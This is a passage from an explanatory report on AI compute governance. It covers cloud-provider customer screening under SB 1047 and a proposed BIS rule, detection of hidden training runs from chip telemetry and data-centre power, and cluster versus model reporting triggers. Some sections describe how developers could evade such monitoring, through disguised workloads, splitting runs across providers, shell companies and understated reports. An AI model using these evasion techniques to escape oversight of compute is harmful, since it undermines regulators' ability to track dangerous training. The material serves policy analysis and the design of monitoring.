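The July version also let a judge order a shutdown only if the model had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The final text allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief", which left judges more discretion. On this point the bill moved away from what the Foundation wanted. In practice a court would be unlikely to shut down a lawful model without evidence of harm, but an operator under pressure from officials might do so voluntarily, and the bill gave the customer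 no right to notice or appeal.

A shutdown could also affect models other than the one that caused concern, because the duty covered any resources the customer was using to train or run models, and a large customer might be running dozens. The bill required developers to consider whether shutting down a covered model would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, but did not require operators to do the same.

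### Where the federal proposal stands

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, including its customer-screening duties, in September 2024. BIS accepted comments on the federal proposal until 29 April 2024 but did not issue a final rule before the change of administration. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The entry was last checked against the source in March 2025, and BIS does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn the rule since.

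The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not cancel Executive Order 13984, which President Trump had signed. BIS could therefore still require providers to identify their foreign customers, and the Secretary could still adopt the special measures. BIS cited Executive Order 13984 but not 14110 as a legal authority for the proposed regulation, so the list of authorities would need no change.

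The reseller duties are less certain because the instruction to make providers supervise their foreign resellers came from the revoked order. But Executive Order 13984 also calls for procedures to verify foreign "sub-lessees", and BIS could argue that a reseller's customers are sub-lessees.

The training reports have the weakest remaining legal basis. The older order is about identifying account holders and stopping hackers, and doesn't mention training AI models. IEEPA might be broad enough to support such reports, but BIS would probably need a new instruction from the president to use it that way. Without one, a final rule would require providers to check the identity of every foreign customer, including those renting a single server, but not to report any foreign training run, however large.

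## How a cloud provider can tell what a customer is doing

Both screening proposals assumed that a cloud provider would notice when a customer was training a very large model, or at least using enough computing power to train one. The provider normally cannot look at the customer's code, but it knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long. That is usually enough to decide whom to screen. It is harder to tell what the customer is doing with the chips. A developer that owns its cluster has no outside provider to watch it.

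### Counting chip-hours

Under Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal, a provider keeps a running total of each customer's chip-hours and converts it into operations. Warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold give the provider time to check the customer's identity. A customer who reaches the threshold without passing the checks loses access. The provider reports customers to the government only if they fit an official "high-risk" profile, for example because they appear on an export blacklist, have unclear funding or want far more computing power than today's leading models need.

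For a threshold of 10^26 operations, the calculation for H100s at 16 bits and 40% utilisation is:

operations per chip-hour = 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18

chip-hours needed = 10^26 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million

A customer with 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 58 days. The first warning would come after 29 days and the second after 47. The table shows how the number of chip-hours changes with precision and utilisation.

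| Utilisation | Chip-hours at 16 bits | Chip-hours at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94 million | 47 million |
| 40% | 70 million | 35 million |
| 50% | 56 million | 28 million |
| 100% (theoretical maximum) | 28 million | 14 million |

A customer who is billed for 35 million chip-hours and runs the chips at 40% utilisation has either reached the threshold or got halfway to it, depending on the numerical precision used, which the bill does not show. To be sure of catching every customer who reaches the threshold, a provider would have to start screening at 14 million chip-hours. It is also easy to miscalculate the number of operations. Heim and colleagues give 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation as an example of a 10^26-operation run, but at 16-bit precision that comes to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

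The total can also overstate how much computation went into a customer's largest model. Egan and Heim note that developers refine their models repeatedly, so a project may use two to four times as much computation as the final training run. A customer who has used 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of that.

These errors matter mainly for customers near the threshold, and Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below it or well above it from the start. Someone who wants tens of thousands of chips usually has to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider learns about a large run before it begins. The warnings would therefore mainly catch customers who add capacity later.

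### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and studied the privacy policies of several more. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Does the provider collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Often |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
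| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code, data and model settings | No | The provider never sees them |

Contracts generally forbid providers from inspecting a customer's code or data without permission, except to maintain the machines or obey the law. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which uses security features in the chips to block even the provider's access. The same features might eventually let a customer prove a single fact, such as which data it used to train a model, without revealing anything else. As of early 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

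A provider that measures how busy the chips are can replace its assumed utilisation with a real figure. The resulting estimate of computing power is only an upper limit for any one model, because a customer with 50,000 chips may be training one large model, training a hundred small ones or running a chatbot. Traffic between servers can help distinguish these cases, since machines that exchange no data are not training a model together.

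Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by cutting customers off. Providers already keep most of the records and can easily close an account. Their security is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against a hostile government. Verification is the least developed role. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognise large-scale training and count the operations, but could not check which data a customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. For the same reason, providers could not block one dangerous model while leaving the customer's other work alone.

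### Telling training from other work

Training calculates and applies updates to a model's parameters, which inference does not do. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, and a developer cannot avoid the extra computation without giving up those updates.

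A data centre's electricity use also differs between training and inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady load near full power for days or months, with sudden drops towards the idle level that last only seconds. Demand from inference varies more randomly. Chips that train together reach their peak power together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites cloud data in which training left only about 3% of power capacity spare for extra servers, compared with 21% for inference.

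Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a computer could recognise training from nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second in 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. It needed no access to code or data and did not slow the chips down. A rival method that reads more detailed counters adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, which is too much for paying customers.

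They then spent five rounds disguising training and retraining the classifier on the disguises. On kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average if the evader had not studied it. If the evader had studied it, the classifier caught only 43–87% of training under such disguises. One of these evaders ran a private copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. On servers with several chips, where the evader also had to hide the traffic between chips, the classifier still caught at least 99.6% of training.

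Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a single H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, with a probe outside the chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that the classifier had not been trained on. They also tested four ways of disguising a workload, and the classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which mixed inference with fine-tuning that changes few parameters, was detected 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during each parameter update raised this to at least 98%.

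The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. If they slowed a run of 70 million chip-hours by the same amount, it would need about 98 to 229 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra time would cost roughly $55 million to $317 million. The customer would also use up the chip-hour allowance sooner, so hiding the training from a classifier would increase the usage shown in the accounts. The light fine-tuning that was hardest to detect cannot be used to train a large model from scratch.

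A provider could instead record what a customer's permitted work looks like and flag anything different. Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a small model in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But it depended on a reference recording free of hidden training. In one test, when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

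None of these experiments used more than eight chips at once, so nobody has shown publicly that the methods work on a commercial cluster of 50,000 chips. The error rates would also be too high for automatic reports on every customer. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be prohibitive if each false alarm went to a regulator. A provider that checked only its few largest customers would have few false alarms and could ask for an explanation before reporting anyone. Heim and colleagues suggest roughly this approach, in which the provider asks customers to declare what they plan to do, compares the declarations with its measurements and follows up only where they disagree.

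### Customers who use several providers

A developer who rents a third of the necessary chips from each of three providers would stay below the 50% warning level at all of them. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of dividing bank deposits to avoid reports on transactions above $10,000. Training at several sites at the same time requires the low-communication methods described earlier. A developer could also train at one provider for a few weeks, then move the partly trained model to another.

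Heim and colleagues argue that structuring becomes impractical for the next generation of models, which typically needs about ten times as much computation as the last. A run of 10^27 operations would have to be split among more than ten providers to stay below 10^26 at each, and few companies have that much capacity. This is a good argument for models far above the threshold, but a weak one for a run just over 10^26, which would need only two providers, or three to avoid the warnings as well.

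They also recommend that providers record how fast a customer computes as well as the total number of operations. A customer using 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The provider can see on the first day that this is fast enough for a 10^26-operation run, even if the customer plans to leave after three weeks. Capacity is therefore useful for screening individual customers as well as for registering clusters.

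The main remedy for simultaneous structuring is for providers to share information. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let two providers find their shared customers without revealing the others. The equipment would cost little, but competitors who exchange customer data may break antitrust law. Officials have allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance or a new law for computing. The method fails if the customer uses a different name at each provider.

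Kryś and colleagues suggest watching how much data a group of chips sends out and to which addresses, but note that a developer can hide the pattern by exchanging updates less often. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) judges that monitoring internet traffic is probably ineffective against a capable developer, and that chip tracking and whistleblowers are more promising. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic and propose a detection method based on what cloud providers can realistically observe. Rahman and Tajdari point out, however, that such detection works only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

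*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a broader objection from internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing and that governing it would require controlling all such computing. His argument is persuasive for small models but weaker for runs that need 70 million chip-hours on recent hardware, because so few companies can supply that many.

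### Resellers and shell companies

Resellers can make a chip-hour count misleading. If a reseller has 200 small customers, their combined use may exceed 10^26 operations even though none is training a large model. A developer who buys through several resellers may never appear in the count. Shell companies cause the same problem, because one owner can rent under several names.

Egan and Heim propose that providers ask large customers who owns them and, where relevant, whom they sublet to, and they also suggest government spot checks. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks do on risky clients, which can include paying for an intelligence report on the owners. These checks are expensive, but few customers would need them. Banks have to check far more people, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing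 financial crime in 2022. Shell companies remained a problem despite this spending.

The history of banking also suggests that providers might not make much effort unless someone enforced the rules. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, though customers also became more evasive. SB 1047's maximum penalty for an operator's first violation was a tenth of that, before adjusting for inflation.

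### Leased sites and owned clusters

Some customers rent whole machines without the provider's usual software, an arrangement called "bare metal". According to Heim and colleagues, the provider still controls the network, but the customer is responsible for all the software on the machines. This makes readings from inside the chips much less trustworthy.

A customer who leases an entire site of 100,000 H100s for a year has paid for 876 million chip-hours, more than twelve times the 70 million needed for 10^26 operations. The provider can immediately identify such a customer from the chip-hour count, but can't tell from it whether the customer is training models or only running them. If the customer brings its own chips and rents just the building and electricity, the landlord may not even have a reliable count of the chips.

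A landlord or regulator could still check for AI training by measuring a site's electricity use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method based on how power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second during training. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second, which a regulator could attach to the site's supply without having to trust the operator.

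Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per round succeeded, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, this variation also increased the computation needed to reach the same quality by 93–267%. These results are promising for a cheap device, but they come from a mathematical model of a data centre. Other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

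Developers who own their clusters are the largest gap, because they include some of the leading AI companies. Their computing staff could do the same counting as a cloud provider, but Heim and colleagues warn that a company has little reason to report itself. They see a similar conflict of interest where a provider has close financial ties to a developer. They suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that keep providers independent enough of their customers. The government would have to hire experts to carry out inspections, and requiring providers to be independent could break up partnerships that developers rely on for money and chips.

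An owner can also falsify the readings that its chips report. Rahman and Tajdari's method would therefore need tamper-resistant chips that sign their measurements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a more ambitious version in which the operator declares whether each job is training or inference, and the chip's security features help verify the declaration. Manufacturers have tried to lock down hardware in similar ways and left exploitable flaws. An operator might also mix chips that lack these features into the cluster.

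*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of their work for inspectors to sample. It proves that a developer cannot improve its chances of avoiding detection by spreading a run over more chips for less time each. If each chip saved one snapshot per 10,000 hours of use, a run of 70 million chip-hours would leave about 7,000 snapshots on average, whether the developer used 50,000 chips or 100,000. Snapshots would be a strong check on owners, but chip-makers would have to build in the feature and inspectors would need access to the chips. For clusters already in use, a regulator would probably have to rely on inspections, whistleblowers and power meters.

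## What a cluster trigger catches and misses compared with a model trigger

Executive Order 14110 used both a model trigger and a cluster trigger, and each would have covered cases that the other missed. In the simplest case, a long training run on a cluster below the capacity threshold would have been covered only by the model trigger.

### Training time at a given capacity

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the length of a run:

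days = operations ÷ (capacity × utilisation × 86,400)

| Capacity (operations per second) | Days to reach 10^26 at 40% utilisation | Days at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 10^20 (the threshold) | 29 | 58 |
| 5 × 10^19 | 58 | 116 |
| 3 × 10^19 | 96 | 193 |
| 8 × 10^18 | 362 | 723 |

A cluster with a capacity of 3 × 10^19 operations per second is below a third of the threshold, but it can train the same model as a cluster at the threshold by running 67 days longer. The cluster trigger would miss that training run, which the model trigger would catch.

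The 20% column may be closer to practice for some developers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed utilisation of 15–35% for the main part of training on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks and the chips spend much of their time producing those attempts.

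Competition also discourages slow training runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 partly because market pressure left no time for a larger run. A leading company that won't accept a few months' delay is unlikely to spend a year training on a small cluster. A developer less concerned with being first might do so, especially if it wanted to avoid reporting.

A regulator could close much of this gap by lowering the capacity threshold. At 40% utilisation, a threshold of 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second would cover every cluster that could finish a 10^26-operation run within 100 days. Covering every cluster that could finish one within a year would require a threshold of about 8 × 10^18, the capacity of roughly 8,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. That lower threshold would bring in many more owners, most of whom would never attempt such a run.

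### How AI companies divide their computing power

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses a small part of the company's computing. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with three developers' total spending on computing for research and development. The rest of the money went on trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that the developers never released.

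The table combines their results with other estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company and period | Computing for R&D | Final runs as a share of R&D | Computing to serve customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of its computing | – | About half |
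| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | – | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | – | Less than a third |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | – |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | – |

The OpenAI inference figure for 2024 comes from press reports that Epoch AI collected, and the even split for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI derived Anthropic's 2025 inference spending from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so that figure is only approximate. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, as described in Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

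Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending rather than operations. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%, much closer to the other two.

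OpenAI's final runs in 2024 therefore accounted for about 7% of its total spending on computing, including both R&D and inference. A model trigger would apply to any of those runs, and any trial runs, that were large enough. A cluster trigger would apply to the machines behind all of the company's work, if they were in large enough clusters.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, but the company's total capacity rose over 2025 from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. An official who saw only the training compute of OpenAI's main models might have concluded that the company was slowing down.

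### Work that stays below the model threshold

A cluster with exactly the threshold capacity, running at 40% utilisation for a year, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Its owner could train 14 models with 9 × 10^25 operations each without exceeding the model threshold. The total would be more than 12 times the threshold, but a model trigger counts each model separately.

Few developers would plan their work this way just to avoid a report, because a single larger model is usually more useful. The bigger omission is ordinary research, which is how a company learns to make its next model better. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, apart from final training runs. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have paid for about 32 runs of 10^26 operations on H100s. The research probably involved fewer operations than that, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

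Inference can also partly substitute for training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines two ways this could weaken a model trigger, both of which the philosopher Toby Ord described earlier. A developer could let a smaller model reason for longer before it answers, or use a model's long reasoning to produce training data for a better model of similar size.

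On a set of difficult science questions, the larger models reached a given score with about 111,000 tokens. The smaller models, trained with about a tenth as much computation, needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score, or 14 times as many. The article's general estimate is higher, at about 25 times. A token from a smaller model usually takes less computation, so the extra computation would be lower than the token counts suggest. If the same trade-off held at a larger scale, a developer could train with 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, stay well below the model threshold and make up some of the difference with inference.

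The substitution has limits. Ruiloba Portilla found that returns diminished as models used more tokens, and that models trained with more computation scored higher at every inference budget, so training compute is still a partial indicator of a model's abilities. Ord's second concern is harder to dismiss, because generating large amounts of reasoning is quickly getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used set of tests has been falling by a factor of about 73 per year. The data cannot show whether AI companies are already using models to improve their successors in this way.

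Companies also do their own research with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Anthropic published figures on this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. AI-driven research took about 12% of the company's R&D computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

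Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If its capacity had not fallen by July and more than half of it went to R&D, a rough calculation suggests that AI-driven research alone used the equivalent of at least 71,000 H100s. A single cluster of that size would exceed the capacity threshold at 8-bit precision. A model trigger would miss this activity unless the agents started a very large training run, while a cluster trigger would show that the machines existed but not that agents were using them.

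### Developers who hide or understate a run

A model trigger usually depends on what the developer reports. Heim and colleagues argue that these reports may be unreliable because companies have growing incentives to obscure their results, and that existing rules lack practical checks such as random inspections. A developer could leave out a run, report its stages separately, or assume a low utilisation when calculating total compute.

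A cluster is harder to conceal than a model because chip-makers, builders and electricity suppliers all have records of it. It is also usually planned long before a developer starts a training run. A regulator that knows the cluster's capacity and how long the developer used it can calculate an upper limit on the training compute.

Suppose a developer uses a cluster of 10^20 operations per second for 60 days and reports a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, just below the model threshold. At its theoretical maximum, the cluster could have performed about 5.2 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the reported figure implies 15% utilisation, at the bottom of the range Denain and Wu assumed. If utilisation were actually 40%, the run would have used about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the model threshold.

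The official has good reason to ask for the developer's records but no proof that the report is false. The cluster may have broken down for weeks, or the developer may have used half of it for inference. The check also works only if the official knows which cluster the developer used, and the three facts required under the 2023 order would not have shown that.

### Owners who train nothing themselves

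According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A register of owners would therefore include Oracle and CoreWeave but might contain little about OpenAI, which was probably the largest user of AI computing among the leading developers at the end of 2025.

Ownership can be a misleading guide to who uses a cluster, even when the owner develops models. SpaceXAI has built large data centres for its own work, but its parent company now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. An official who saw only the register entry could easily assume that SpaceXAI uses all the capacity.

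This makes a cluster trigger much more useful for finding suppliers of computing power, who can then screen their customers, than for finding developers. Egan and Heim wanted their screening scheme to use a threshold based on total operations rather than capacity. A provider could use that threshold to find the customers who had used the most computing power, while a capacity threshold would only identify the provider.

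### Clusters that have nothing to do with advanced models

A cluster trigger could cover many installations that exceed the capacity threshold but do work an AI safety law isn't concerned with. A social media company may use its cluster to choose which posts and adverts its users see. A laboratory may use the same kinds of chips to simulate the climate or nuclear weapons. A cloud company may rent its cluster to thousands of customers who run small models.

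Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. The rest included other developers, so not all of it was harmless. But for a regulator interested only in those five, much of the capacity in a worldwide register would be irrelevant. Epoch AI expected the top laboratories' share to grow.

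Scientific supercomputers are probably the smaller part of this problem for now. Companies owned all 34 sites above 10^20 at 8-bit precision in Epoch AI's June 2026 data, although a database of AI data centres might omit a scientific machine. Recommendation systems and ordinary inference matter more. Google and Meta divide very large numbers of chips between their AI laboratories and other uses, and Google also rents some to outside customers. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many chips go to each use.

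It is debatable whether a report about an inference cluster is a false alarm. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around its customers' busiest hours to reduce costs. The same chips may therefore serve customers during the day and train a model at night. A cluster that serves customers should be reported if the purpose is to find out where large-scale training could happen, but the report mostly wastes an official's time if the purpose is to find out who is training dangerous models.

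### Capable models from small clusters

Both triggers can miss a capable model that needed little computation. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for R&D in a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 8,000 chips for a year. Together they could perform about 8 × 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is 8% of the order's cluster threshold. All of the company's research and training for the year would therefore have fitted on a cluster that the order did not cover.

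Its final runs would also have fallen below the model trigger. They cost about $32 million in total. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about prices and utilisation, that paid for roughly 10^25 operations across all the models, a tenth of the threshold for a single model.

Companies behind the leaders can also save computation by learning from them. Denain and Wu say these companies can use published research, train on text from stronger models, and benefit from knowing that something is possible. They note Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. A company that can skip many experiments this way should spend a larger share of its R&D computing on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and the evidence is weak because the comparison includes only three companies.

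A regulator could respond by lowering either threshold. Lowering the model threshold would be more precise, because it would add only developers who trained models above the new figure, whereas lowering the capacity threshold would add everyone with a medium-sized cluster, including those who use it for other purposes.

### What each trigger can justify

Someone who has a large cluster could train a very large model or let someone else do so. A training run above the model threshold shows that a developer has used computing capacity for that purpose. This difference affects which duties a law can reasonably attach to each trigger.

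Cluster capacity is evidence of means, which can justify requiring a notice because an owner can easily state where a cluster is and how large it is. It can probably also justify duties about the hardware, such as guarding the building or keeping records of who rents the machines. It is a poor basis for safety obligations such as testing for dangerous abilities, because the owner may have no model to test. It is also not evidence that a site is well or badly protected. Of two clusters of the same size, one may hold a badly guarded model that can help with cyberattacks and the other a system for recommending films.

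The Biden administration's order mostly reflected this distinction by requiring much less of cluster owners than of developers. BIS explained in the Federal Register that a cluster owner that also developed large models would have to file both kinds of report. Besides training compute, the order's full definition of those models required at least tens of billions of parameters and either strong performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk or the potential to be easily modified to achieve it. The definition of a cluster has no similar condition about performance at dangerous tasks.

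Training compute is also only indirect evidence of danger. GPT-5 came after GPT-4.5 and was trained with less compute, and a model above the threshold may be harmless. But a model trigger identifies a particular model and a company that can answer questions about it. The developer can test the model, delay its release or strengthen its safeguards, whereas the owner of a rented cluster can do little except cut the developer off.

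The two triggers can work well together, because a regulator with only a cluster trigger would know about many buildings and few models, and one with only a model trigger would depend on developers to come forward. Heim and colleagues present duties for providers as a complement to rules on developers, with the provider as a first line of detection when a developer breaks those rules. A regulator could use notices from cluster owners to decide where to look, and impose safety obligations only after finding a large model.

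### What reports would add to public information

The strongest reason to doubt the value of a cluster register is that outsiders can already find large data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. AI companies have also disclosed information about their computing resources without a cluster trigger. OpenAI has reported that its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic described contracts for about $800 billion of AI chips in its filing, according to Downing.

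Public information is weaker on who uses the capacity. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 show how much uncertainty remained.

| Developer | Estimated computing used, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
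| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide because Epoch AI does not know how their parent companies divide their chips among laboratories, cloud customers and other products. Reports of each cluster's existence, location and total capacity would not have shown this division. They would mainly have given more accurate figures for total capacity, which outsiders can already estimate fairly well.

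A register would still add inconspicuous sites that researchers have not looked for, and it would replace estimates that may be wrong by half with figures from the owners. Under the BIS proposal, officials would also have learned of owners' plans for the next six months, some of them not yet visible from above. Owners can face penalties for lying to the government, but usually not for misleading a journalist. These benefits are smaller for the biggest sites than for medium-sized ones.

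Some newer proposals would require companies to disclose how they use their computing power as well as how much they have. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company published its own figures after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate on slowing down.

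Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that an AI company log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used and who started it. The company would classify each job by whether it helped make AI more capable. Experiments, data generation, training and the internal use of AI for any of these would count. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of the projects it classified as unrelated to capabilities, and an outside auditor would check them.

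This would cover nearly everything a model trigger misses, including small runs and internal agents. But Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies could misclassify research or use computing power from outside the log. They argue further measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, the error at Anthropic at the end of 2025 would have been about 71,000 H100 equivalents, more than a cluster at the 8-bit threshold.

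A cluster register could make such audits more reliable. If owners reported who rented each cluster, an auditor could add up a developer's share and check the total against the developer's log. The 2023 order did not ask for tenants' names, so its reports would have been of limited use for this.

### A much lower limit in a draft treaty

In 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that would halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until developers could build it safely. Its limits on training and hardware are both far below the American thresholds. According to Ruiloba Portilla, who worked on a fellowship with the team but wrote independently of it, governments would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23. Developers would have to declare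 training runs above 10^22 operations and get approval for them.

The draft would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. That capacity is about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at 16-bit precision, roughly 1/6,300 of the 2023 order's threshold. A limit that low makes sense only alongside the low training limits. A cluster at the order's threshold, running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours, so a ban on training runs of that size could not be verified if smaller clusters went unmonitored.

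The table shows how long the largest undeclared cluster would need to reach each training limit at 40% utilisation.

| Training limit | What the draft agreement requires | Time on 16 H100s at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | Declaration, approval and oversight | 18 days |
| 10^23 operations, post-training | Prohibition | 6 months |
| 10^24 operations | Prohibition | 5 years |

The hardware limit therefore works well for enforcing the ban on the largest runs. Someone with 16 chips would need about five years to complete a banned run, or half that at 8-bit precision. The hardware limit is much less useful for enforcing the other limits. No practical capacity limit could prevent every undeclared run above 10^22 operations, since a single H100 could complete a run of that size in less than ten months. For these smaller runs, governments would have to rely on other evidence, such as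 informants or the developer's own declaration.

Ord's argument about inference is also a criticism of the draft, because a developer might improve a permitted model without a large training run. Ruiloba Portilla answers that top performance still requires both training and inference, but concludes that the limits should account for the ability that inference adds. A group might also try to use low-communication training to combine many sets of chips that are each below the limit.

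Another objection is that the limit would burden ordinary users. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers, so the duty would reach universities, hospitals and small companies that have no interest in superintelligence. That would be badly disproportionate if the aim were only to learn where advanced AI is being developed. But the draft is meant to make a worldwide prohibition enforceable, and people who think superintelligence could kill everyone may reasonably accept far more false alarms than a regulator who wants a list of major data centres. Whether the limit is too low therefore depends mostly on whether one accepts the prohibition.

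### The two triggers case by case

The table applies a cluster trigger of 10^20 operations per second and a model trigger of 10^26 operations to the cases above.

| Case | Does the cluster trigger apply? | Does the model trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A run of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the threshold | Yes, before training starts | Yes |
| The same run over about 96 days on a cluster of 3 × 10^19 | No | Yes |
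| A developer hides a large run on a large cluster | Yes, but it reveals only the hardware | Yes, but the regulator needs other evidence to find the run |
| Fourteen runs of 9 × 10^25 operations in a year on one large cluster | Yes | No |
| Large-scale inference or internal use of AI agents | Yes, but it does not reveal the use | No |
| A company rents out its whole cluster and trains nothing | Yes, to the owner | Only to a customer who trains a large enough model |
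| A recommendation system or scientific simulation on a large cluster | Yes, usually to no purpose | No |
| A capable model trained with 10^25 operations on a cluster of 8 × 10^18 | No | No |
| Duties the trigger can justify by itself | A notice, security for the site, records of customers | Testing, safeguards and reports on the model |

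## Why later AI safety laws left out cluster duties

California's SB 1047 had both a model trigger and a cluster trigger. Governor Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed its successor, SB 53, which has only a model trigger. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act also put their duties on companies that develop models. None of these three laws requires operators of large clusters to report them or to screen the customers who rent them. The capacity threshold that took effect in November 2026 is part of an export-control rule, which has a different purpose.

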